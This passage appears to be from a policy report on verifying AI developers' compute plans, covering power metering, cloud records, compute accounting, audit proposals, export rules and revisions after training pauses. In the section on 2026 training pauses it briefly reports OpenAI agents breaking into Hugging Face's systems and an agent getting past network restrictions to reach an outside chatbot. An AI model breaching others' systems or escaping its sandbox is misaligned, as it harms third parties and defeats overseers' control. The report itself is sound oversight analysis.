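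All of these detection rates come from simulated power data. The training part of the simulation is based on published measurements, but the researchers built the inference part themselves and have not checked it against a real site. Bulk inference can also have a regular pulse, so an alarm does not prove that a model is being trained. A large enough battery could also flatten the pulse before it reached the meter. Operators install batteries to protect the grid from these power swings, and Colossus 2 already has a battery facility. A second meter between the battery and the chips would solve this, but installing it requires access to the site.

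If the method works at real data centres, it would help check a compute plan mainly by showing when a run began and ended. The regulator would still need a way to tell the announced run from any smaller runs at the same site.

### Runs spread over several sites

Everything so far assumes that the 100,000 chips are in one place, but developers can also link several data centres and train one model across them. Ontiveros and colleagues described Google as the master of this in 2025, and SpaceX defines Colossus 2 as data centres in Memphis and in Southaven, Mississippi, that form part of a single cluster. Epoch AI's *Data Centers* counts buildings as one site if they have the same operator or chip owner and are close together, usually less than 10 kilometres apart, whether or not a network connects them. One entry may therefore include several separate clusters, and a training run may use data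 centres listed under different entries.

Splitting a run among several sites makes each part harder to notice. If the developer divided its chips equally among five sites, each site would need about 30 MW, and Epoch AI acknowledges that its database may miss many data centres below 100 MW. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) considers groups as small as 5,000 chips. The developer would need 20 groups of that size, each using about 7.5 MW. Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because distributed training lets many sites train one model together.

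Even if the regulator found every site, it would not know whether five data centres that each appear to be training were working on one model or on five. To find out, it would have to examine the network between them, since sites training the same model must keep exchanging large amounts of data. Scher and Thiergart suggest that an agreement could cap the rate at which data moves in and out of a group of chips, allowing enough for the text that inference produces but too little for training with other groups.

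A law that only requires developers to disclose their plans gives them less reason to spread a training run across many sites than a ban would. Scher and Thiergart expect large runs to take place in a few large data centres as long as such runs are legal, and to be spread out mainly by governments or companies evading a ban. If a developer openly plans a multi-site run, it could list every site, with its power and its share of the chips, and the regulator could check each one separately.

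## Can cloud records and usage logs show what the chips were used for?

Cloud records can show how many chips a developer rented and for how long, and they could probably help a regulator tell training from other work. They can't show that the developer trained nothing else. To check that, someone would have to audit how the developer used all of its compute, including any chips it owns.

Invoices, power meters and satellite images are evidence of a developer's capacity, but a compute plan describes allocation, meaning how the developer divides that capacity among training runs, experiments, customers and other uses. The developer's 100,000 H100s could arrive on time and draw 150 MW, but be used for all 90 days to answer customers' questions, with none used for training.

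### How developers divide their compute

The training run that produces a released model usually accounts for a small part of a developer's chip use. The best-documented case is OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI started from press reports of documents OpenAI had shown to investors, which listed $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute. Because OpenAI was spreading the research cost over several years, Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread and counted $2 billion for 2024. This brought the totals to about $5 billion for research and development (R&D) and about $2 billion for inference. Epoch AI then estimated that the final training runs for all the models OpenAI released cost about $500 million together, a tenth of the R&D spending and 7 per cent of the total.

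The estimate has several weaknesses. If Epoch AI had accepted the $1 billion figure for research as stated, the final runs would have been about 12 per cent of R&D. The investor documents dated from September 2024, so they included projections for the last months of the year. They also presumably left out what Microsoft spent running OpenAI's models in its own products.

The least certain part is the cost of the final runs. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI allowed for 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, 90 to 165 days, and $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the low values gives $130 million, and the high values give $1.2 billion. Microsoft owned the data centres OpenAI was using, so its records could have shown how many chips were used and probably for how many days.

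Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their R&D compute spending when they went public in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those figures with estimates of what the companies' released models cost to train. The table adds more recent figures for OpenAI (from Epoch AI) and Anthropic (from Tom's Hardware).

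| Developer and period | All compute | Serving customers | R&D | Final runs as a share of R&D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | About $7 billion | About $2 billion | About $5 billion | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | About $17 billion | About half | About half | |
| Anthropic, first half of 2026 | $8.95 billion | $2.38 billion | At least $5.93 billion, including internal use | |
| MiniMax, October 2024 to September 2025 | | | $141 million | 22.6% |
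| Z.ai, July 2024 to June 2025 | | | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Denain and Wu also point out that they measured spending rather than operations. Chips are idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending.

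These proportions also change quickly. Inference took less than a third of OpenAI's compute spending in 2024 and about half in 2025. At Anthropic, the share spent on serving customers fell from at most 44 per cent in the first half of 2025 to at most 27 per cent a year later. A regulator therefore can't work out the size of a developer's next training run by applying a typical ratio to the size of its fleet.

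### What a cloud company can see

To bill a customer, a cloud company has to know who the customer is, which chips it used, how many and for how long. The company also runs the network, so it can measure how much data passes between the machines.

The developer's run would use 216 million chip-hours (100,000 chips for 2,160 hours). At the prices Epoch AI allowed for GPT-4.5, it would cost between $324 million and $648 million. Hindustan Times' *The desperate hunt for AI computing power is upending Silicon Valley* reports, citing the research firm SemiAnalysis, that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose 60 per cent over the past year. If the developer had expected to pay $2 an hour and the price rose that much, the same computing would cost $691 million instead of $432 million.

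A regulator should therefore ask for chip-hours as well as the amount paid. A bill of $432 million could cover 144 million chip-hours at $3 each or 288 million at $1.50. At 40 per cent utilisation, the first would provide 2.1×10^26 FLOP and the second 4.1×10^26.

Even an exact number of chip-hours leaves some doubt, because typical utilisation could put the total anywhere from 2.3 to 3.8×10^26 FLOP.

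Long contracts make billing records even less informative. A customer that leases a whole cluster for five years pays for it whether the chips are training a model, serving users or switched off. Hindustan Times reports that established suppliers now require multi-year contracts with larger down payments. Bills will therefore increasingly show what a developer reserved rather than what it used, and the regulator would then need the provider's technical data on how busy the chips were.

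Heim and colleagues judge such data would probably be enough to recognise large-scale training. A single job occupying all 100,000 chips for three months, with heavy traffic between them, would be hard to pass off as a chatbot service. Thousands of short jobs on a few hundred chips each would look more like experiments. But without the customer's code and data, the provider couldn't tell whether the long job was training the model in the plan or a different one.

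One possible way around this is confidential computing, in which the chip runs a program in a sealed area that even the provider can't read, and issues a signed statement about which program ran. Heim and colleagues suggest that a customer could use it to prove details of a training run without handing over the code. They say providers may be able to offer this after more research. They also say that making job classification methods resistant to evasion is an unsolved problem, so a method that works on honest customers might fail when a customer tries to disguise a job.

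Heim and colleagues want cloud companies to play a role like that of banks, which have to identify their customers, keep records and block suspicious payments. A cloud company would keep usage records, check customers' statements against them and, in some cases, refuse to supply chips. The comparison suggests a weakness, because a bank sees only its own accounts and can miss money a customer holds elsewhere.

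### Plans that are too large and plans that are too small

Outside records can show that a developer's plan exceeds its computing capacity, but detecting a plan that understates the true amount requires an audit of how that capacity is allocated.

If the developer announces 3.1×10^26 FLOP over 90 days but has only 20,000 H100s, the provider's records would be enough to show that the plan was impossible, because those chips could perform only 1.5×10^26 FLOP in that time even at peak 16-bit speed. Musk similarly overstated when he claimed that Colossus 2 had reached a gigawatt, and researchers could refute that claim from satellite images alone.

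Suppose the developer has as much compute as OpenAI, and its plan of 3.1×10^26 FLOP understates what it will do. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025. At 40 per cent utilisation, that fleet could perform about 5.4×10^27 FLOP in 90 days, 17 times the amount in the plan. The chip invoices, power bills and satellite images would be equally consistent with the announced run alone, a run ten times as large, or the announced run and several others.

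Understatement is also more worrying than exaggeration for a government that wants warning of dangerous models. A developer that understates its planned compute could avoid the duties that apply above a compute threshold, or train a model that the regulator isn't prepared to test. Exaggeration may mislead investors, but it only leads the regulator to prepare for a larger model than the one the developer trains.

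Usage records can reveal an understatement if they cover all the chips used in the training run. If the whole run was in one provider's data centres and the provider logged 500 million chip-hours of training instead of the planned 216 million, the regulator would know that the plan was wrong. Complete records are much harder to get when the developer uses several providers or owns its chips.

### Developers that own their chips or rent from several companies

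Many leading developers have no outside cloud provider whose records could be checked. Google DeepMind and Meta's Superintelligence Labs belong to companies that own very large fleets of chips, and SpaceXAI, which now includes the former xAI, has its own data centres. By Epoch AI's median estimates, these three used slightly more than half of the compute of the five largest developers at the end of 2025, and the usage records for that share are internal documents. Epoch AI can't say how Google and Meta divide their chips between their AI laboratories, cloud customers and other products, and its 90 per cent range for Google DeepMind runs from about 1.0 to 2.5 million H100-equivalents.

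Heim and colleagues argue that a developer should not escape oversight by treating its computing as internal. A law could require Google's cloud division to report on Google DeepMind as it would on any other customer. This would produce the same records, but the cloud division and Google DeepMind would answer to the same chief executive.

Anthropic rents its chips from several companies. UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*, which relays a report in Fortune, describes software that Anthropic built to distribute its work across these companies' different chips. Anthropic is therefore the only company that sees all of the work, since each supplier sees only what runs on its own machines. A regulator could collect and add up the suppliers' records if it knew about every supplier.

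Anthropic also plans to depend less on cloud companies that compete with it. It will lease computing capacity itself, while other companies provide the buildings and power and run the data centres. If more developers do this, more of the relevant records will be held by developers instead of cloud companies.

A supplier that owns a stake in the developer, as Amazon and Google do in Anthropic, might also hesitate to report a discrepancy that could reduce the value of its investment. Laws that require suppliers to keep records and penalize false ones would lessen this problem, as they do for auditors and banks.

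### Rules about knowing the customer

The US government has twice tried to make data centres identify who uses their chips. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies, and foreign companies that resell their services, to verify foreign customers' identities and report when those customers trained large AI models. Arnold & Porter's *Department of Commerce Proposes Rule on IaaS Product-Related Customer Identification* (2024) says the Secretary of Commerce could have exempted some providers and restricted some foreign customers. ("IaaS", infrastructure as a service, means renting out computers rather than finished software.) The proposal also aimed to stop foreign hackers from using American servers, according to BIS's *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024).

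The rule would not have covered an American developer's training run. Heim and colleagues recommended extending record-keeping to domestic customers who use compute on the scale of the most advanced models, because the government would otherwise learn least about the companies most likely to build such models.

Cloud companies objected to the proposal for other reasons. i2Coalition (2024), an association of internet infrastructure companies, argued that the proposal covered an incoherent range of services, gave too little guidance on what counts as an acceptable identity check, and ignored "market realities" about who has access to customer information. The complaint about access is also relevant to compute plans, because a company that sells capacity through a reseller may never learn who runs the jobs.

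AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed the rule as a proposal in March 2025, two months after President Trump rescinded the executive order that called for reports on foreign training runs.

The government returned to the question in November 2026, this time to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips they are not allowed to buy. BIS had previously advised that renting out computing capacity fell outside export controls because the provider ships nothing to the user, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). On 15 November, BIS (2026) announced an interim final rule that changes this, and the rule took effect four days later, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) confirms.

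A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a foreign data centre that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. At 40 per cent utilisation, that many would need slightly more than a year to perform 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, so almost anyone training a model above that threshold would have to rent more than the limit.

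BIS expects exporters to keep records of the foreign data centre's checks on its customers, including who directly or indirectly owns them. If the data centre can't or won't answer, the exporter has to resolve the doubt before shipping. These records identify the customer but don't show the size or purpose of a training run, and they can be wrong if the data centre doesn't know who the real user is. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* reports that capacity already reaches Chinese companies through intermediaries that look harmless, and questions whether the government will enforce the rule. It adds that the rule doesn't currently cover data centres inside the United States.

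Under one exemption in the rule, no licence is needed if the customer uses the compute only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that chooses which videos to show. ChinaTalk points out that DayOne, which runs two large data centres in Malaysia, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from one customer with a short-video platform, probably ByteDance. To decide whether such a customer qualifies, BIS would have to know what the chips are used for, which it can't learn from the customer's name and ownership.

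### Accounting for every chip-hour

Scher and Thiergart describe a method, compute accounting, meant to close this gap. A data centre's operator keeps a registry of what its chips did. A verifier tests whether the entries are true, then subtracts the confirmed chip-hours from the total the chips could have run. If too few hours remain for a prohibited training run, the verifier can conclude that none took place. Scher and Thiergart had in mind a treaty that limits large runs, but a regulator could use the same calculation to look for a run that a developer failed to disclose.

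The site with 100,000 H100s has 216 million chip-hours available in 90 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP at 50 per cent utilisation would need about 56 million of them. Once the verifier has confirmed what the chips did for 160 million chip-hours, about three-quarters of the total, it can rule out a hidden run of that size at that utilisation.

The standard of proof is far higher for a developer with a large fleet. A fleet equivalent to 1.74 million H100s provides about 3.8 billion chip-hours in 90 days, and 56 million chip-hours is 1.5 per cent of that. The verifier would have to account for more than 98 per cent of the developer's computing in those three months.

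The same arithmetic applies to the compute within a declared run. Suppose a developer declares a training run of 10^25 FLOP, and records show that the chips assigned to it performed 1.5×10^25. The extra 5×10^24 FLOP is more than DeepSeek used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3. It could be recomputation or failed experiments, which the European counting rules exclude, or a second model. A registry would let the regulator find the entries that account for the difference and test them, whereas with only a total it could do little except ask the developer.

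#### Testing the entries

A verifier can rerun part of the declared work and check whether the results match. This requires the developer's code and data, and a data centre secure enough to hold them. Scher and Thiergart say this would be difficult between rival states, because both would have to trust the same data centre. A government checking a domestic company has an easier task, since only the company has to trust that the site won't leak its secrets.

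Another test would use records made by the hardware. In one design, a secure processor next to each AI chip would save snapshots of the chip's memory, which a verifier could compare with the declared work. An enclosure would destroy the chip if it detected tampering. Neither the developer nor the cloud company could easily edit the resulting usage record. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought one version could be designed and tested in less than two years and then fitted to existing chips. But they said most of the methods they described needed years of research before anyone could use them.

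Employees can also provide evidence of what the chips were used for. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to be effective. A large training run involves many engineers who know what they are working on, and a developer would find it harder to keep every employee silent than to keep false entries consistent with one another.

### The November 2026 proposals to audit allocation

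Two proposals in November 2026 would apply this kind of accounting to whole companies. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) proposes that developers regularly report how they use their compute and that third-party auditors verify the reports. His aim is "pacing", which means delaying the date at which AI reaches a given level of capability. For example, a government could limit the compute used for AI research, but only if it could tell how much developers were using for it.

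According to Lifland, an auditor has to check both that the compute it can see follows the claimed allocation and that the company isn't using other compute the auditor can't see. He argues that even a rule requiring approval before each training run would need both checks, since a company could train on chips the auditor didn't know about. He says he has medium confidence in the overall argument.

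A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, set out a method in four steps:

1. **Logging.** The company records every job its chips do, with the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the user. For research and training jobs, it also records the code, the datasets and any further jobs they started. For inference, it records the model, the number of tokens and whether the output later feeds into training.
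2. **Classification.** AI systems and human reviewers sort the jobs into those that improve the company's AI capabilities and those that don't. The company converts different chips to a common unit and estimates how much capacity stood idle.
3. **Disclosure.** The company publishes the shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error and descriptions of a random sample of projects it classed as not improving capabilities.
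4. **Audit.** A third party verifies the disclosure.

In their example of a disclosure, research that improves capabilities takes 64 per cent of the company's compute and serving customers takes 19 per cent. Another 2 per cent serves customers, but the company also trains on the results. Safety checks on customers' use and other research take 4 per cent each, and 7 per cent is idle.

A report like this would not confirm a compute plan. At a company with 1.74 million H100-equivalents, the planned run on 100,000 chips would take up less than a tenth of the main research category. Even the idle share, at about 122,000 chips, would be larger than the run. The log behind the report would be much more useful. An auditor could find every job that contributed to the announced model, add up the chip-hours and compare the total with the 216 million in the plan. The auditor could also look for other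 large training jobs that the plan left out.

#### What an error of 6 per cent would mean

Dean and Larsen consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, because a company under pressure to slow down would have strong reasons to cheat. It might use compute outside the audited system or describe research as something else. They estimate that, with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6 per cent even under that pressure. This figure does not come from an audit.

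An error of that size would be acceptable for their purpose, because auditors could still easily detect the change in their example of pacing, where capabilities research falls from 66 to 20 per cent of the company's compute. The error would matter more when checking a single run. If the 6 per cent is a share of all the company's compute, it would equal about 105,000 H100s at a company of OpenAI's size, slightly more than the developer plans to use for its whole training run. Auditors could therefore confirm how a large developer divided its compute overall and still miss a second model as large as the announced one.

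Dean and Larsen also want false reports to carry a penalty. They suggest that companies first include the disclosures in the safety frameworks they publish under California's SB 53, and later move them to financial filings or a form required by law. They acknowledge that executives might still lie, or that employees might hide work from leadership. But they expect a chief executive who is liable for the numbers to check them more carefully, which could expose errors before any outside audit.

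#### Objections to auditing and pacing

Research that improves capabilities is hard to separate from research that doesn't, and Dean and Larsen admit that they can't define the boundary crisply. *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August by AI Futures Project, the group that later published Lifland's essay, said regulators would find the distinction very difficult because companies know more about their own work and most research does both. That proposal would have required companies to publish the code and results of their safety research, so that any company using it as a cover for other work would be helping competitors. The distinction matters less for checking a compute plan, because the auditor has to know whether a job helped to produce a particular model. That is easier to establish from code and stored weights than whether the job made AI safer.

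A commenter on the AI Futures Project proposal objected that no existing statute mentions compute allocation, so the government would need a new law and couldn't pass one in time. This is a stronger argument against limiting research compute than against asking developers about it, because the Commerce Department has already surveyed developers under the Defense Production Act.

Disclosure also carries legal and commercial risks. *AI Pacing Agreements*, published by the law firm Holland & Knight, warns that courts could treat an agreement among developers to slow down as a conspiracy to restrict output under American antitrust law, and that such agreements also raise trade secret problems. Publishing figures frequently would let each company see how much its competitors were spending on research. Confidential reports to a regulator would avoid much of this. Lifland considers publication desirable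 but less essential than the audit.

Fist, Khan and colleagues wrote in August, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, that they weren't certain the benefits of governments slowing AI development would outweigh the harm, especially if governments regulated badly. The Institute for Progress report behind their recommendations proposes that companies move compute away from risky research only after automated AI research has crossed a threshold for severe risk. Fist, who also helped write *Governing Through the Cloud*, and his colleagues nevertheless recommended that the government learn more about automated AI research and speed up work on verification technology.

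## How far ahead can a plan be checked, and what if it changes?

Outsiders can check a developer's planned computing capacity months or years ahead, because buildings, power and chips take that long to arrange. They can check a planned training run only shortly before it starts, when the developer commits particular chips to it. The plan may change before then, even if the developer described it truthfully. Several planned runs changed at short notice in 2026, so a disclosure rule needs a way to tell an honest change of plan from a false statement.

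### How early each part of a plan leaves evidence

A company can contract for power years before its chips arrive. In July 2026 OpenAI announced a data centre in Georgia that will take 3.2 gigawatts from the utility Georgia Power. According to *OpenAI被曝大幅上调2030年前算力预算支出* (秦, 2026), the utility will deliver this power in phases from 2028 to 2032. Georgia Power therefore knows about some of this capacity six years in advance.

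Builders also need transformers, which can take almost a year to arrive, according to The Business Times' *Google, Blackstone cloud venture faces delays at data centre sites*. The article also cites a May 2026 JPMorgan Chase report, which found that builders had yet to start on more than 60 per cent of the capacity planned for 2027. They would have about 19 months to finish it by the end of that year. Converting an existing building can be faster. xAI had cooling for about 200 MW at Colossus 2 six months after it bought the warehouse.

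Chip contracts usually come later. In April 2026, Anthropic announced its agreement with Google and Broadcom for capacity starting in 2027, at least eight months ahead. Some contracts give less certainty. Once the initial periods of its deal with SpaceXAI end, Anthropic can leave with 90 days' notice, so a regulator could then count on that capacity only about three months ahead.

There is little public evidence of how far in advance developers assign chips to a training run. The "weeks" in the table are an inference from how quickly developers changed their plans in 2026.

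| Part of the plan | Lead time | Record it creates | Who holds the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid power | About 18 months to six years (OpenAI in Georgia) | Connection request, supply contract | Utility or grid operator |
| Site and construction | About 19 months or less for most capacity due in 2027; six months for a converted warehouse | Land purchase, planning application, permits, satellite images | Local authorities and the public |
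| Transformers | Almost a year | Purchase order | Manufacturer |
| Chips, bought or rented | Eight months or more (Anthropic's TPUs) | Order, lease, delivery note | Seller or cloud company |
| Assignment of a cluster to a run | Probably weeks | Job schedule, internal budget | Developer, and sometimes its cloud company |

Suppose the developer is building a new 150 MW site for its run on 1 March 2027. A regulator could have found the power contract in 2025, the transformer order in early 2026 and the chip contract in summer 2026. These are evidence that the developer will have 100,000 chips. Only the job schedule, perhaps in February 2027, would connect those chips with a run of 3.1×10^26 FLOP.

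A developer with OpenAI's fleet could free 100,000 H100-equivalents without a new site by reassigning about 6 per cent of its chips, and none of the earlier records would show this in advance. Records of construction and chip orders are therefore most useful for checking plans for runs too large for the hardware a developer already has.

The earliest records are also the least reliable. The Business Times reports that executives at Google and Blackstone's cloud venture now give data-centre projects a 50 per cent chance of meeting their delivery dates, down from 90 per cent three years ago. Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays* (2026) reports that at least 47 large American projects were delayed, withdrawn or blocked in 2026, and that analysts at Bernstein judged only about 35 per cent of the planned pipeline credible. A regulator should therefore treat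 a developer's long-range capacity plan as closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

The American rule proposed in 2024 would have covered plans up to six months ahead. Six months before a run, a developer would normally have ordered the hardware but might not have assigned the chips. BIS could have checked developers' statements about clusters against other companies' records, but not most of their statements about runs. The European duty depends on when the developer knows that its model will cross the threshold, so the available evidence varies from case to case. A rule designed around the lead times would require a capacity plan a year or more ahead and a separate notice, a few weeks before each run, naming the chips, the site and the start date.

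### OpenAI's spending plans

Spending projections extend furthest ahead and are the easiest to revise. OpenAI told investors in February 2026 that it would spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. In July, *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* (Hess, 2026) reported a 25% increase. In September, the Financial Times described a company presentation projecting about $856 billion in spending on computing power and infrastructure by the end of 2030, according to CNA's *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports* (2026).

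The last figure is 43 per cent above the first, but the three figures may not be successive versions of one plan. *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026) dates the presentation to July, the same month as the report of $750 billion. The higher figure may include infrastructure that the lower one leaves out. A regulator with dated plans and a fixed definition of "compute spending" could tell a change of plan from a difference in accounting.

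The plan also depends on OpenAI's sales. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030* reports that the company expects annual revenue to rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030. In November OpenAI cut the target for its current funding round from at least $30 billion to at most $20 billion, according to Veja's *A ressaca eleitoral que ameaça os planos bilionários da OpenAI*. The Indian Express' *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep* reports that its finance chief, Sarah Friar, denied it had scaled back its fundraising and said its data-centre expansion would continue. The $10 billion cut is little more than 1 per cent of $856 billion, so it is weak evidence of a smaller compute plan.

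None of these totals would help a regulator check a particular run. The lowest and highest differ by $256 billion, which would pay for about 590 runs like the developer's at $2 per chip-hour.

### The training pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both changed their training plans in 2026, though neither was short of chips or power. In July, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning (RL) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It disclosed the pause on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and said that its "largest planned frontier RL run" was still on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported on 1 September that the run had restarted on 28 August.

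The August post calls the run "planned", while the September post describes it as restarted after a pause. Readers cannot tell whether the run had used some of its compute before the pause. A plan that listed each run separately, with the compute used so far, would make this clear.

On 20 September an agent in a training run got past network restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI paused training again and announced the pause five days later. Instead of restarting the affected run, it decided to replace it with a new one that included more safety training, according to the Chinese news site 千龙网's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026). Training resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The public learned of the resumption on 23 October, according to The Straits Times'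 *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Anthropic postponed an entire pre-training run. By 24 November it had told the news outlet Axios that it had delayed a stage of pre-training, according to Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026). On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the run had moved from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He would extend the delay if safety progress by January was not satisfactory, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*.

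| Change of plan | When it happened | When it became public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses reinforcement learning for two weeks | After the July incident | 18 August |
| OpenAI restarts its large reinforcement-learning run | 28 August | 1 September |
| OpenAI pauses training again | 20 September | 25 September |
| OpenAI resumes training | 1 October | 23 October |
| Anthropic moves pre-training from November to January | Date of decision not public | 24 November, with dates on 30 November |

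A regulator could not have detected any of these changes from invoices or satellite images, because the hardware stayed where it was. OpenAI also kept serving customers and continued smaller training jobs after the first pause, so its chips may have stayed in use. To detect the changes, the regulator would have needed job logs or a message from the company.

The proposed American rule would not have guaranteed that message, because its notifications were quarterly. If Anthropic had reported its November run on 15 October and then decided on the delay, BIS could have kept preparing until 15 January for a model whose training had not begun. The October notification would still have been technically correct, because a January run also falls within six months. Exact dates make a plan more useful and easier to check, but developers have to correct them more often.

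### A data centre that lost its main customer

A cancelled or delayed data centre usually leaves evidence earlier than a postponed training run. In September 2025 Microsoft and the British company Nscale announced a data centre in Loughton, near London, with 23,040 Nvidia GB300 chips and 50 MW of power. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Reportedly Pulls the Plug on UK Supercomputer Unveiled During Trump's Visit* (2026) reports that the centre was due to open by the end of 2026 but that Nscale postponed the opening to 2027. Grid officials reportedly told Nscale that they did not expect to supply the site until the 2030s. In October 2026 the press reported that Microsoft had ended its contract.

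Local residents could have doubted the first opening date before then. The site was a scaffolding yard, and the council granted planning permission only in mid-2026, about six months before the planned opening. The grid operator had stronger evidence, because it knew when it could supply power. Microsoft's decision to leave was private until the press reported it.

These records would have given a regulator reason to doubt the site's schedule, but they are not good evidence about Microsoft's total compute. Microsoft could put the chips elsewhere, and Nscale says it is still committed to Loughton and is looking for other sources of power.

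Project Jupiter, a data centre in New Mexico that Oracle plans to use for OpenAI, shows how a delay can be hard to see from outside. In September Oracle sent its partners a force majeure notice, warning that events outside its control, namely problems with power supply and permits, might prevent it from meeting a contract. Kiến Thức's *Siêu dự án AI Stargate 500 tỷ USD mắc kẹt* reports that construction of the buildings continued, so the project would have looked on course in a satellite image. The same article says investors were reportedly trading the project's loan of about $18 billion at a discount, which would have been an indirect clue. According to 정 (2026), in *美 AI 데이터센터 건설 차질 늘어⋯전력난·자금 부담 탓*, Oracle says it is keeping the original start date, so a regulator that saw only that date would have missed the risk.

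### How a rule could treat an honest revision

If regulators fined developers whenever a run differed from the plan, they would discourage the delays they might most want. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A fine would add to what a developer already loses by delaying. It would make more sense to penalise a developer for failing to report a change, or for filing a plan it already knew to be wrong.

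The developer would file a new version within, say, two weeks of a significant change, and the regulator would keep every version with its date. A change would count as significant if it fell outside a tolerance band. If the band allowed a start date to move by 30 days, Anthropic's delay would require an update, but an 11-day pause would not. OpenAI's decision in September to abandon one run and start another should require an update however short the pause, because the plan no longer describes the same run.

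A rule could allow a 30 per cent margin on the amount of compute, as the European Commission does for estimates. After the run, the developer would report the actual inputs alongside the planned ones. The outcome below is invented.

| | Plan filed in October | Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 March | 12 April | Six weeks late |
| Chips | 100,000 | 110,000 | +10% |
| Days | 90 | 95 | +6% |
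| Utilisation | 40% | 42% | +5% |
| Training compute | 3.08×10^26 FLOP | 3.75×10^26 FLOP | +22% |

The total is within the margin, but the separate inputs are more useful to an inspector. The cloud company can confirm the extra chips and days, but the inspector would need the developer's own logs to check the higher utilisation.

A percentage margin allows a lot of extra compute when the plan is large. Thirty per cent of this plan is more than 9×10^25 FLOP, about nine times the European threshold, so a developer could train a second regulated model within the margin. The rule could prevent this by applying the margin only to the named run and requiring a separate notice for any other model above the threshold. It could also allow a wide margin a year ahead and a narrower one once the developer has assigned the chips.

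Developers would have to give a reason for each deviation, and some reasons are easier to check than others. A supplier can confirm that chips arrived late, and a utility can confirm that power was delayed. Only someone with access to the company can check a safety reason. The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that evaluate AI safety, found vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review but had not verified the company's fixes. Anthropic's reason is even harder to check, because Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay.

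Safety measures can also change how much compute a project needs. OpenAI estimates in its August post that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the compute used by the inference it monitors. A developer that introduced such monitoring halfway through a run would use more chip-hours than planned, without training a larger model.

### What a record of past plans would add

A regulator cannot tell whether a developer's forecasts are reliable from an account of a finished run, however detailed, unless it also has the earlier plan. When OpenAI released its Astra model in September, it said that its largest training run so far had used more than 100,000 chips, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). A regulator with an earlier plan could have compared that figure with the planned one.

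After several runs, the regulator could adjust the compute figure in a new plan for the developer's usual error. If past runs used 20 per cent more compute than planned on average, the regulator should expect a run planned at 3.1×10^26 FLOP to use about 3.7×10^26. It would also learn how late the developer's runs tend to start and how long before a run the developer settles the details, which would help in choosing the notice period. But at Belfield's rate of one or two frontier runs a year, comparing five plans with the actual runs would take two and a half to five years, and the developer's methods could change in the meantime.

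Sceptics could object that a plan the developer may freely revise commits it to nothing. The developer could file a plan for 3×10^26 FLOP, raise it to 3×10^27 the day before training and still comply with every reporting duty. Investigators could compare the dated versions with internal budgets and job schedules, which might show that the developer had intended the larger run all along. That evidence would help to punish a false plan, but the regulator would still have lost its warning time.

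The rule could impose a waiting period on increases. Developers could reduce or postpone a run at once but would have to give, for example, 30 days' notice before using more compute than the band allows. Some legitimate research would have to wait, and the regulator would need access to usage records to enforce the limit. Developers that have to buy or rent more chips first already face much of that delay because of lead times. The waiting period would matter most for developers with large fleets of chips, because they can multiply the size of a run by moving chips from other work.

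## How well does planned compute predict capability as methods improve?

Suppose the regulator has confirmed the chips, the dates and the utilisation, and knows that the run will use 3.1×10^26 FLOP. The developer can use its own smaller runs to predict quite accurately how well the finished model will guess the next word of a text. It can also predict some test scores, but nobody can reliably predict when a model will acquire a particular dangerous skill. The regulator can predict less, because it has only the compute figure. Any prediction also goes out of date as developers find ways to get more from the same compute.

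### From compute to loss

According to scaling laws, a model's loss, its error in predicting each token of a text, falls as a power of training compute:

L = E + a × C^(−b)

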